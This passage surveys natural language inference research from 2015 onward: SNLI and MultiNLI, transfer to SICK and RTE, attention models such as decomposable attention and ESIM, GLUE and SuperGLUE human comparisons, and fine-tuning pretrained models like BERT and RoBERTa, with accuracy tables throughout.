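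With the full training set, both models' learning curves were still rising, and the LSTM's was somewhat steeper. Bowman and colleagues took this as a hint that the LSTM would do better than the word-pair classifier with more data. Training accuracy pointed the same way. The word-pair classifier had nearly memorised its training pairs, getting 99.7% right, while the LSTM got 84.8% right, so there was still room for a larger LSTM to fit the data better.

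All the systems still made mistakes despite the size of the dataset. They missed the connection between "beach" and "surf", although that pair is common in the training data. They answered "entailment" when the premise described a woman preparing ingredients for a bowl of soup and the hypothesis said that a soup bowl prepares a woman. Caption writers usually make the main thing in the picture the subject of the sentence, and the workers followed them, so a system can do well on SNLI by assuming that the two sentences have matching parts. Such a system also gets the answer wrong when a German shepherd bites a man in the premise and a man bites a dog in the hypothesis.

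### Moving a trained network to another dataset

If the LSTM had learned something general about English, it should be useful on other inference data. Bowman and colleagues tested this on SICK in three ways.

| Training data | Accuracy on the SICK test set |
|---|---|
| SICK only (about 4,500 pairs) | 71.3% |
| SNLI only (about 550,000 pairs) | 46.7% |
| SNLI first, then SICK | 80.8% |

For the last row, they kept the weights learned on SNLI, replaced only the final layer, which outputs the labels, and continued training on SICK in small steps so that the model would not lose what it had learned from SNLI.

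Trained only on SNLI's half a million labelled pairs, the network scored ten points lower on SICK than the 56.7% it would have got by always answering "neutral". Differences in labelling explain this better than subject matter, which can't be the main reason because Marelli and colleagues also built SICK from captions of photos and videos. The network labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, and Bowman and colleagues suspected that this was due to small differences in how the task was presented to annotators. SICK also contains randomly paired, unrelated sentences, which count as neutral. SNLI treats both sentences in a pair as descriptions of the same photo, so sentences about unrelated activities contradict each other. Contradictions are also rarer in SICK, at about 15% of the test pairs compared with a third in SNLI.

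Trained on SICK alone, the network memorised every training pair and still scored below the hand-built classifier, which got 77.8% on SICK. Trained on both datasets, it beat the classifier and came within four points of the best SICK system, which scored 84.6%. Adding SNLI's 550,000 pairs to SICK raised the score by 9.5 points, and adding SICK's 4,500 pairs to SNLI raised it by 34. The network learned most of its English from SNLI and learned what the labels mean on this test from SICK.

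The same procedure failed on RTE-3. Bowman and colleagues tried several ways of training on its 800 development pairs, but none gave a competitive score, which they attributed to the small training set and the unfamiliar kind of text. Giampiccolo and colleagues give an example whose premise reports that Parviz Davudi represented Iran at a meeting of the Shanghai Co-operation Organisation, which binds Russia, China and four Central Asian republics. The hypothesis is that China is a member. The photo captions used to build SNLI don't cover membership of international organisations. SICK was much closer to SNLI, because Marelli and colleagues had removed names and dates.

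RTE-3 had at most a fifth as much adaptation data as SICK, and its source was much less similar to SNLI's. The failure shows that SNLI's size could not make up for both differences at once. It doesn't show which difference mattered more. Training the SNLI network on only 800 SICK pairs would have helped to settle that, but Bowman and colleagues report no such run.

### Letting the two sentences meet

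The first LSTM trained on SNLI encoded the premise as 100 numbers, independently of the hypothesis. Those numbers therefore had to include any detail the hypothesis might mention, such as the colour of a coat or the number of people. Much of the work on SNLI from 2015 to 2017 aimed to remove this bottleneck.

Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, attributed the earlier failures of neural networks at entailment to the lack of large, good datasets, and they developed their models on SNLI within weeks of its release. Their first change was to start the LSTM that processes the hypothesis from the memory that another LSTM had built up over the premise. The second LSTM could then process each word in the context of the premise, instead of summarising the hypothesis separately. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 80.9%, though some of the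 gain may have come from using different word vectors and keeping them fixed during training, which they thought reduced overfitting.

Their second change was attention, a method that translation researchers had introduced shortly before. The network keeps its output vector for every premise word and averages these vectors with weights that depend on the hypothesis, so the premise words that matter most for the hypothesis count most. Computing this average once, after the last word of the hypothesis, gave 82.3% accuracy. Computing it again for every word of the hypothesis gave 83.5%. Also weighting the hypothesis words for each premise word did not help (83.2%). Rocktäschel and colleagues suspected that this was because entailment runs only one way and they had used the same parameters for both directions.

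The weights often look sensible. In one pair, where the hypothesis gives the wrong colour for a coat, the weight fell on "pink", the coat's colour in the premise, rather than "yellow", the colour of a toy. In other pairs the network matched "trashcan" with "garbage can", and "kids" with "boy" and "girl". These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Rocktäschel and colleagues chose them by hand from small random samples. They also warned that the network could base its answer on information that had not passed through the attention step.

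### Attention without word order

In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), Parikh, Täckström and colleagues at Google asked whether a network needs to represent whole sentences at all. Suppose the premise is that Bob is in his room but cannot sleep because of the thunder and lightning outside. It is hard to put all of that into one vector, but easy to see that "Bob is awake" follows by matching "awake" with "cannot sleep", and that "It is sunny outside" doesn't by matching "sunny" with "thunder and lightning". The PASCAL systems of Hickl and Bensley had lined up words in a similar way, with hand-made features.

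Their model has three steps, which they named attend, compare and aggregate. Write aᵢ for the vector of the i-th premise word and bⱼ for the vector of the j-th hypothesis word. The attend step first gives every pair of words a score:

eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ)

F is a small neural network, and the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so the score is high when F maps the two words to similar vectors. The scores for one hypothesis word then become weights that add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the premise words:

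αⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖⱼ)

The result, αⱼ, is the part of the premise that corresponds to hypothesis word j. For example, suppose the premise is shortened to "Bob hears thunder", the hypothesis word is "sunny", and the invented scores are 0 for "Bob", 1 for "hears" and 3 for "thunder". The exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so αⱼ is mostly the vector for "thunder".

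In the compare step, a second small network G takes the vectors for "sunny" and its αⱼ side by side and outputs a new vector, which can encode that the two are incompatible. The model also does this in the other direction, finding the part of the hypothesis that matches each premise word and comparing the two. The aggregate step adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence and passes the two sums to a final network, which predicts the label. Training adjusts all the parts together using only the labels, without annotations of which words correspond.

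Applying F to each word separately reduces the computation. For a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8, F runs 22 times, while a network that took in each pair of words would run 112 times. A computer can also apply F to all the words at once, unlike an LSTM, which has to process them in order.

This model scored 86.3% with 382,000 weights, while the best earlier system used 3.4 million to reach the same score. A variant that also gave each word some context from its own sentence, with an adjustment for distance, scored 86.8%.

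The basic model ignores word order, because sums come out the same in any order. It would have to give the same answer to "Turkey is defeated by Latvia" and "Latvia is defeated by Turkey", the hypotheses from the 2005 challenge. It failed on an SNLI pair in which the premise has a band playing while fans watch and the hypothesis has the band watching the fans play. Parikh and colleagues concluded that comparing pairs of words matters more than representing whole sentences, "at least for this task". The qualification is important because the score, though impressive for so small a model, also shows how few SNLI pairs depend on who did what to whom.

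### ESIM

*Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) brought back LSTMs with ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model). Before the attention step, ESIM runs one LSTM over each sentence from left to right and another from right to left, so each word's vector reflects the words around it. The attention step is almost the same as in decomposable attention, but without F. ESIM then joins four vectors for each word: the word's own, one for the matching part of the other sentence, the difference between the two, and their entry-by-entry product. The difference and product are meant to make clashes such as "open" and "closed" easier to detect. A second pair of LSTMs runs over the results, and the model predicts the label from the average and maximum of their outputs.

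ESIM scored 88.0%. Removing only the first LSTMs lowered the score to 86.3%, the same as the basic decomposable model's. Removing only the second LSTMs lowered it to 87.3%, and removing only the difference and product to 87.0%.

Chen and colleagues also built a version that followed the grammatical tree of each sentence. Averaging its predictions with ESIM's gave 88.6% accuracy. Replacing the grammatical trees with arbitrary ones that merged neighbouring words gave 88.2%, so grammar accounted for about 0.4 points, or about 40 of the 9,824 test pairs. The tree model took about 40 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 6 for ESIM.

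The table follows the scores on SNLI's test set. The counts of weights leave out the word vectors.

| System | Year | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, general measurements only | 2015 | | 50.4% |
| Classifier with word and word-pair features | 2015 | | 78.2% |
| LSTM, sentences processed separately | 2015 | 221,000 | 77.6% |
| LSTM, hypothesis processed after premise | 2015 | 252,000 | 80.9% |
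| The same with word-by-word attention | 2015 | 252,000 | 83.5% |
| Decomposable attention | 2016 | 382,000 | 86.3% |
| The same with attention within each sentence | 2016 | 582,000 | 86.8% |
| ESIM | 2016 | 4.3 million | 88.0% |
| ESIM averaged with the grammatical-tree model | 2016 | 7.7 million | 88.6% |

The networks gained 11 points on the same training pairs, so that part of the progress came from better design. But the better designs still needed a large training set. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2017), by several of the same researchers, reports that ESIM scored 62.4% when retrained on a random 0.8% of SNLI, about 4,000 pairs. That is worse than the simple word-pair classifier. SICK's training set is nearly the same size, so anyone who had invented ESIM in 2014 would have had little reason to think it was good.

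### Words that the captions left out

By 2017, Williams and colleagues thought SNLI had little left to measure because the best models were within a few points of human accuracy. A 2018 test showed that those models still lacked some very basic knowledge.

The 2017 work on external knowledge starts from a premise about a lady standing in a wheat field and a hypothesis about a person standing in a corn field. If no training pair has "wheat" in one sentence and "corn" in the other, a network has little chance of learning that a wheat field is not a corn field. Word vectors can even mislead it, since the two words occur in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. ESIM labeled such a pair an entailment.

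Chen and colleagues added WordNet to ESIM to make KIM (Knowledge-based Inference Model). For each pair of words, KIM gets five numbers, which record whether the words are synonyms, whether they are opposites, whether the first is a broader term than the second, whether it is a narrower one, and whether both are kinds of the same thing, as wheat and corn are both cereals. This raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.6% with 4,000 training pairs, but only from 88.0% to 88.6% with all of SNLI. With half a million training pairs, ESIM seems to have learned nearly everything that WordNet could add.

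Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested that kind of knowledge directly. They made 8,193 new pairs by swapping single words, so a system needed to know only how the two words relate. Although the new pairs were simpler than SNLI, models trained on SNLI lost between 11 and 33 points of accuracy on them. The decomposable attention model fell from 84.7% on SNLI in their run to 51.9% on the new pairs, and ESIM fell from 87.9% to 65.6%. Adding MultiNLI to the training data reduced the losses somewhat.

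ESIM's accuracy varied widely with the kind of word. It got 96% of the pairs about colours right, 25% of those about countries, 21% of those about ordinals such as "first" and "second", and 3% of the 60 about planets. Photo captions often mention colours but rarely planets. KIM, which used the same training pairs and WordNet, scored 83.5% overall. Adding WordNet raised accuracy by 18 points on this test set, compared with 0.6 points on SNLI's own.

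## What did MultiNLI add to SNLI?

SNLI, which was built from photo captions, has few examples of some common kinds of word. Williams and colleagues counted how often these occur in the development pairs of SNLI and of their own corpus, MultiNLI. Modal verbs such as "can" and "should" occur in 28% of MultiNLI's pairs but fewer than 1% of SNLI's, so a model could ignore them and lose almost no accuracy on SNLI. Verbs of belief, such as "know" and "think", occur in 19% of MultiNLI's pairs and also in fewer than 1% of SNLI's. Negation occurs in 31% of MultiNLI's pairs and 5% of SNLI's, and "if" in 15% and 4%.

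This narrowness was one of their two complaints about SNLI. The other was that models had little room left to improve. ESIM already scored 88.0%, and a single annotator's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time.

### Ten kinds of English

Nine of MultiNLI's ten genres come from the Open American National Corpus, a freely available collection of American speech and writing. For the tenth, fiction, Williams and colleagues gathered stories by Isaac Asimov, Agatha Christie and others. The last column of the table below gives ESIM's accuracy on each genre after training on MultiNLI.

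| Genre | Source of premises | Training pairs | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Mysteries, westerns, science fiction and other stories, 1912–2010 | 77,348 | 73.0% |
| Government | Reports, speeches, letters and press releases | 77,350 | 74.8% |
| Slate | Magazine articles on popular culture, 1996–2000 | 77,306 | 67.9% |
| Telephone | Transcribed phone conversations, 1990–91 | 83,348 | 72.2% |
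| Travel | Berlitz travel guides | 77,350 | 73.7% |
| 9/11 | Report of the commission on the 2001 attacks | 0 | 71.9% |
| Face-to-face | Transcribed conversations, early 2000s | 0 | 71.2% |
| Letters | Letters asking for charitable donations | 0 | 74.7% |
| OUP | Oxford University Press books on textiles and child development | 0 | 71.7% |
| Verbatim | Short articles on linguistics for general readers | 0 | 71.9% |

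Each of the ten genres has 2,000 development pairs and 2,000 test pairs, but only five have training pairs. Test pairs from those five form the matched test set, and test pairs from the other five form the mismatched one. A model trained on MultiNLI therefore gets two scores, one for the genres in its training data and one for new genres.

As with SNLI, each worker got a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per label. Because one set of instructions would hardly suit both phone calls and government reports, Williams and colleagues wrote five. One covered the five written non-fiction genres and another covered the two kinds of conversation, while fiction, letters and the 9/11 report, which might upset people, each had their own. Each set had its own examples and answers to common questions. The definition of entailment was also a little wider than SNLI's, since a hypothesis didn't have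 to be strictly true if it was "appropriate" whenever the premise was. That presumably helped with questions and greetings, which are neither true nor false.

Williams and colleagues expected trouble with coreference because a line from a government report, unlike a caption, does not describe a photograph. To their surprise, some piloting and discussion with the workers was enough to deal with this, and people agreed on the labels about as often as they had for SNLI. One pair they disagreed on has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian", from Slate, and the hypothesis that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. The gold label is neutral, since a person can eat dairy without loving cheese, but one of the four people who checked the pair chose entailment.

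### How much harder was it?

Williams and colleagues trained three networks. The simplest adds up the word vectors of each sentence, another runs LSTMs over it in both directions, and the third is ESIM. All three scored about 15 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI when trained on the dataset they were tested on. ESIM got 86.7% on SNLI, slightly below the figure its inventors reported, and 72.3% on MultiNLI's matched test set.

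Some of that drop came from the training run. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained ESIM with its original code and got 76.8% on the matched development set, still 11 points below its 88.0% on SNLI.

The constructions that SNLI lacked don't explain the drop. ESIM got about 72% of all the development pairs right, 72% of those with a modal verb such as "should" and 71% of those with a belief verb. Pairs with comparatives or superlatives, such as "larger" and "best", were the hardest group at 69%. But these figures are weak evidence that ESIM understood "should", because the pairs were grouped only by which words occur in them, and in many pairs with "should" the label depends on some other word.

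### Half a million captions made no difference

ESIM trained on MultiNLI scored 60.7% on SNLI, 26 points lower than ESIM trained on SNLI. SNLI's sentences are shorter and simpler than MultiNLI's, so the gap can't be due to harder text.

Williams and colleagues also trained on both datasets together, using all of MultiNLI and a new random 15% of SNLI in each pass through the data. That 15% was about 82,500 pairs, roughly as many as one MultiNLI genre, so captions did not dominate the training data.

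| ESIM's training data | SNLI test | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.7% | not reported | not reported |
| MultiNLI | 60.7% | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| MultiNLI and SNLI | 79.7% | 72.4% | 71.9% |

Adding SNLI's caption pairs to the training data raised the score on SNLI by 19 points but did not improve the score on MultiNLI. Because the pairs were sampled, this is a milder test than adding all 550,000 at once, but the network would still have seen a large share of them over several passes.

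A smaller experiment better separates the effect of training-set size from that of domain. Williams and colleagues trained the word-vector model on one genre at a time and on a 15% sample of SNLI, so every training set had about 80,000 pairs. The model trained on SNLI's captions did worse on every MultiNLI genre than a model trained on any single MultiNLI genre. On travel guides, for example, it did worse than the model trained on phone calls.

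Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the missing direction and tried newer models, including KIM (ESIM with WordNet added) and BERT (a pretrained transformer). Their MultiNLI scores are for the matched development set.

| Training data | Test data | ESIM | KIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 66.4% | 68.5% | 80.4% |
| Both | SNLI | 87.5% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
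| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.8% | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 59.2% | 61.7% | 75.5% |

WordNet, which had helped KIM so much on pairs that differ by one word, added only about two points here. BERT lost much less than the other models when the datasets were switched, but it still lost 10 points on SNLI and 8.5 on MultiNLI. Training on all 942,854 pairs from both datasets left ESIM half a point worse on SNLI than training on SNLI alone. None of this helped with SICK, where even BERT trained on both datasets got 59.1%, barely above the score for always answering "neutral".

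Extra pairs therefore improve a model on text similar to their source, and SNLI's pairs all came from one kind of text. It is less clear which similarities matter. The two datasets differ in vocabulary, sentence length, the instructions given to workers, whether workers could assume a shared photograph, and possibly the workers' habits of wording. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suspected that those habits mattered, but their experiment changes all these things at once, so it can't separate their effects.

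### Why unseen genres cost almost nothing

ESIM scored only 0.2 points lower on the mismatched genres than on the matched ones, a smaller drop than expected if domain matters so much. Its scores varied far more between individual genres. It did worst on Slate, despite having 77,306 training pairs from that genre, and second-best on letters, with no training pairs.

Part of the explanation is that the held-out genres are not very different from the training genres. The 9/11 report resembles other government reports, and face-to-face conversations resemble phone calls. The word-vector model trained only on telephone pairs got 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a percentage point more than on phone calls. With five varied training genres, at least one is also likely to be close to any new text.

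The hypotheses may also help explain the near-tie, since the same pool of workers wrote them for all ten genres. A model that learned those workers' habits could use them on every genre. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this with BERT on the matched part of MultiNLI. Telling the model who had written each pair raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%, so the writers do have habits that a model can use. But when they held out all the pairs by a group of five writers, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 4.6. Adding some of a held-out writer's pairs to the training data made little difference, which suggests that some writers' pairs are just harder. Individual habits therefore explain little of the near-tie. The test doesn't rule out a larger effect from the instructions and three-sentence format that all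 the workers shared.

Williams and colleagues expected a gap between matched and mismatched accuracy once models fitted the training genres more closely, but no real gap appeared. Google's T5 scored 92.2% on the matched test set and 91.9% on the mismatched one, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021). By 2026 some researchers no longer treated the mismatched set as a change of domain. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, a study of how small models handle data unlike their training data, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) count both MultiNLI sets as familiar and SNLI as unfamiliar. Their small DeBERTa model, trained on 50,000 MultiNLI examples, scored 87.4% on matched pairs, 87.2% on mismatched pairs and 82.7% on SNLI.

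Training on a wider variety of text than MultiNLI's ten genres can also help. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) describes a training set of machine-written pairs from many more kinds of text, including essays and Reddit titles. On 11 unfamiliar tests of factual consistency, a small T5 model trained on this set did about 7% better than the best alternative among models trained on MultiNLI, ANLI and a third dataset. The new set also balanced the labels and the lengths of the premises, so the wider variety may not explain all of the improvement.

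### The RepEval shared task

MultiNLI's first competition ran in 2017 at RepEval, a workshop on evaluating vector representations of language. Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, required each system to turn each sentence into one fixed-length vector without looking at the other sentence. This ruled out attention between sentences, which had driven progress on SNLI. The organisers wanted to compare how well systems represent meaning, and they thought systems that used such attention differed mostly in how they lined up words.

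Five teams entered, all with bidirectional LSTMs, and all beat the organisers' LSTM baseline of 67.0% on the matched set. A combination of several models by the ESIM researchers came first, with 74.9% on both test sets. The best single model, by Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal, got 74.5% on matched pairs and 73.5% on mismatched ones. Both beat the 72.3% that Williams and colleagues had got from ESIM, even though ESIM could compare the two sentences word by word and these systems could not. Better LSTM design accounts for some of this. One team gained over 2.5 points just by taking the maximum of the LSTM's outputs instead of their average.

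Participants could also train on SNLI, and the organisers encouraged it. The winners did without.

Nangia and colleagues were surprised that no system did much worse on the mismatched set, and concluded that the systems had learned fairly general representations of meaning. But another of their tests showed that the sentence vectors also carry information about genre. For each of 1,000 sentences from the matched test set, they found the sentence with the most similar vector. In four of the five systems, the two sentences shared a genre about 67% to 74% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. Part of this effect is trivial, because the nearest sentence was often a hypothesis written for the original sentence.

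### The same pairs in fifteen languages

SNLI and MultiNLI are both in English. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) extended MultiNLI's test material to 14 more languages, including French, German, Swahili and Urdu. The researchers first collected 7,500 new English pairs, 750 from each of ten text sources, using MultiNLI's procedure and pool of workers. The fiction came from *Captain Blood*, a 1922 novel. Professional translators then translated every pair, which made 112,500 pairs in all, including the English. They translated premises and hypotheses separately so that no information from one could carry over into the other, and the researchers copied the labels from the English pairs.

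Translation can change the correct label. In one case "upright", which follows from "standing", became "sitting upright" in Chinese, which turned the entailment into a contradiction. Such cases seem rare. Two bilingual annotators labelled 100 pairs each in English and in French, matching the original labels on 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French.

XNLI has no training set of its own, because it tests whether a model trained on English can work in other languages. Translating each test pair into English by machine and classifying the result was the simplest approach and worked best. An LSTM that got 73.7% on the English pairs got 70.4% on French this way and 59.3% on Urdu. Training an encoder for each language to imitate the English one did worse in every language, with 67.7% on French and 55.7% on Swahili. Conneau and colleagues acknowledged that translated pairs can't capture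 differences in how speakers of different languages would write or judge a hypothesis.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In 2018 MultiNLI became part of a larger test. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, into a benchmark with one overall score and a public leaderboard. Four of the nine are inference tasks:

- MNLI is MultiNLI with its three labels, scored on both test sets.
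- QNLI pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia and asks whether the sentence contains the answer.
- RTE combines old PASCAL data.
- WNLI takes a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, replaces the pronoun with one of the candidates, and asks whether the result follows from the original.

For RTE, Wang and colleagues pooled the first, second, third and fifth PASCAL rounds and merged "unknown" and "contradiction" into "not entailment". They left out the fourth round because it was not publicly available, and the sixth and seventh because those required systems to search documents. The result has about 2,500 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs, which is exactly the combined size of the four original test sets.

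GLUE also has a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples, which experts wrote to cover particular problems such as double negation. Each pair appears in both directions. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse is neutral, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. Participants had to run their MultiNLI model on this set, but the results don't count towards the GLUE score.

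GLUE's overall score is a plain average over nine tasks, four of which are inference tasks. WNLI's 146 test pairs therefore count as much as MultiNLI's 20,000. This weighting matters because researchers came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress in language processing, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues.

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on GLUE. They showed crowd workers brief instructions and 20 solved examples for each task, then had five workers label each of up to 500 test items and took the majority answer. People averaged 87.1. The best system on 24 May 2019 scored 83.9, up from 70.0 at GLUE's launch about a year earlier. By early July a system had reached 88.4.

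That system beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. People got 92.0% on MultiNLI's matched set and 92.8% on the mismatched one, so even T5's later scores were nearly tied with theirs. The comparison also favours the machines in one respect. The workers had seen 20 examples of each task, while a fine-tuned model had 393,000 from MultiNLI alone from which to learn how that dataset separates neutral from contradiction. Nangia and Bowman called their figure conservative for this sort of reason. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common but wrong claim that BERT itself passed the human level, when it scored 80.5.

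Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) had already prepared a replacement for GLUE, *SuperGLUE*, with eight harder tasks, two of them inference. One is RTE, kept from GLUE because the best system still scored more than seven points below people. The paper lists only 300 test pairs for RTE, probably a misprint for 3,000, since it describes the data as the same as GLUE's. The other is CommitmentBank, which has 250 training pairs and uses a clause from the premise as the hypothesis. For example, a speaker's question "do you think we are, setting a trend?" does not entail that they are setting one. MultiNLI was no longer among the tasks, but the baselines used it as extra training data, which raised BERT's score on RTE from 71.6% to 79.0%.

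Models took a little longer to pass the human score on SuperGLUE. When it launched in May 2019, the best baseline averaged 71.5 and people averaged 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and a combination of DeBERTa models reached 90.3 a week later, as *DeBERTa* (2020) reports. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that DeBERTa passed people on average but not on every task. On RTE, for example, DeBERTa scored 93.2% and people scored 93.6%. The human scores are also uncertain. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that some of them are based on only 100 test items, with the majority vote of five crowd workers as the human answer.

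## Are large labelled sets still needed once a model is pretrained?

The networks of 2015 to 2017 had to learn from labelled pairs how words combine into sentences. A pretrained model has already learned much of this, because predicting missing words across millions or billions of words requires grammar, the meanings of words in context and many facts about the world. In principle, it then only has to learn from the labelled pairs what the three labels mean. The first results were consistent with this idea on large datasets but not on a small one.

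### GPT, BERT and RoBERTa

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained this transformer to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. To fine-tune it for inference, they joined the premise and hypothesis into one text with a marker between them and added a final layer that turns the model's output into one score per label. For three labels, this layer has about 2,300 weights. Fine-tuning also adjusts all the pretrained weights, but those start from useful values.

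GPT scored 82.1% on MultiNLI's matched test set, against 72.2% for an LSTM baseline from GLUE. Radford and colleagues also trained the same architecture on the labelled data alone to see how much pretraining contributed. Averaged over both MultiNLI test sets, it scored 75.7% without pretraining and 81.8% with it. On QNLI, which has 108,000 training pairs, pretraining raised the score by 17 points.

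GPT had learned some word knowledge of the kind that SNLI lacked. OpenAI reported in its announcement that GPT scored 83.75% on the 2018 test in which sentence pairs differ by a single word. KIM had needed WordNet to do as well.

GPT did badly on RTE, GLUE's pool of old PASCAL data. It scored 56.0%, only six points better than guessing, while an LSTM trained on several GLUE tasks at once got 61.7%. Without pretraining GPT scored 53.8%, so pretraining on 7,000 books added about two points. Radford and colleagues noted that RTE was one of their smaller datasets, with 2,490 training pairs. Since GPT had done well on larger inference sets, they thought it would probably benefit from training on several tasks too, but they had not tried this.

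Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) changed the pretraining task in *BERT*. Their model predicts 15% of the word pieces in a passage, most of them blanked out, and can use the text on both sides of each one, whereas GPT can use only the text to the left. It also learns to judge whether one passage followed another in the original document, which Devlin and colleagues expected to help with tasks about pairs of sentences, such as inference. They pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia.

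| Model | MultiNLI matched | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on several GLUE tasks | 72.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT | 82.1% | 56.0% |
| BERT, smaller version | 84.6% | 66.4% |
| BERT, larger version | 86.7% | 70.1% |

The smaller BERT has nearly the same design and size as GPT, so the ten-point difference between them on RTE must come from pretraining. BERT learned to fill in missing words using context on both sides, trained on an extra task and saw more text, and any of these or some mixture could explain the difference. The extra task probably wasn't the reason, because accuracy on MultiNLI stayed the same or rose slightly when Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated BERT's pretraining without it in *RoBERTa*.

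"RoBERTa: A Robustly Optimized BERT Pretraining Approach" concluded that BERT had not been trained enough. RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture but was trained for longer, on over 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. It set a new best on RTE and scored 90.2% on MultiNLI. ESIM had scored 72.3% on MultiNLI two years earlier after training on the same 392,702 labelled pairs.

### Training on MultiNLI first

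RTE remained difficult. Fine-tuning the larger BERT on small datasets sometimes failed, so Devlin and colleagues ran it several times with different random starting points and kept the run that did best on the development set.

In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) fine-tuned a pretrained model on a large labelled dataset before fine-tuning it on the small one they cared about. Bowman and colleagues had done something similar in 2015, when they trained an LSTM on SNLI before SICK. Phang, Févry and Bowman compared four large datasets for the middle step. Two were MultiNLI and SNLI. In the third, the model had to judge whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. They made the fourth themselves by swapping words in sentences from books, and the model had to tell the real sentences from the scrambled ones.

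| Middle step | Examples in the middle step | BERT's accuracy on RTE development pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.0% |
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 83.4% |
| SNLI | 550,000 | 80.1% |
| Quora questions | 364,000 | 74.7% |
| Real or scrambled sentences | 600,000 | 59.6% |

The largest intermediate dataset reduced performance the most, so the number of examples can't explain the gains. Models improved when the intermediate data trained them on the same kind of judgement as the final task. Even SNLI, which is built from photo captions, added ten points on a test made largely from news.

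Training on MultiNLI before RTE raised accuracy on RTE's 3,000 test pairs from 70.1% to 80.1% for BERT and from 56.0% to 69.1% for GPT. Radford and colleagues had guessed roughly right, although GPT did slightly better when trained on the two datasets one after the other than on both together (70.4% against 68.6% on the development pairs).

When BERT was trained on MultiNLI first, it scored 82.7% on the RTE development set with only 1,000 RTE training pairs. Without that step, it scored 70.0% with all 2,500.

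These development scores are noisy, though. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the full RTE training set twice, once for their main comparison and once for a comparison that capped every dataset at 5,000 examples, which is more than RTE has. Each time they kept the best of 20 runs, which scored 70.0% in the first comparison and 74.0% in the second. A four-point difference can therefore be luck, which casts doubt on the gain from Quora but not on those from MultiNLI and SNLI. The middle step also made the runs more consistent, and fewer ended up near chance.

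Liu and colleagues used the same step for RoBERTa, starting its RTE training from the version fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The step mattered less by then. According to *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020), RoBERTa got 83.5% on RTE without a middle step, and MultiNLI added 3.1 points. Used instead, CosmosQA (questions about everyday stories) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) added 5.1 and 4.8 points, though neither is labelled for inference.

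RoBERTa without the MultiNLI step thus scored about the same as BERT with it. On this one small test, longer pretraining on ten times as much unlabelled text helped about as much as MultiNLI's 393,000 labelled pairs.

### How much accuracy do the last 388,000 pairs buy?

Phang and colleagues also cut down the training data for MultiNLI itself. These are development-set scores, and BERT's scores with the two smaller training sets are again the best of 20 runs.

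| MultiNLI training pairs | BERT | BERT, SNLI first | GPT | GPT, SNLI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.7% | 78.6% | 55.7% | 76.8% |
| 5,000 | 77.1% | 80.6% | 68.8% | 78.3% |
| 393,000 | 86.2% | 86.1% | 81.2% | 81.1% |

BERT needed somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 training pairs to do better than ESIM trained on all 393,000. Going from 5,000 pairs to the full set still added nine points for BERT and twelve for GPT, so a large labelled set was worth having in 2018.

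The earlier result that caption pairs don't help on MultiNLI applies to a model that already has 393,000 MultiNLI pairs. The SNLI columns show that caption pairs add 21 points for GPT when it has only 1,000 MultiNLI pairs.

### What a prompt is worth

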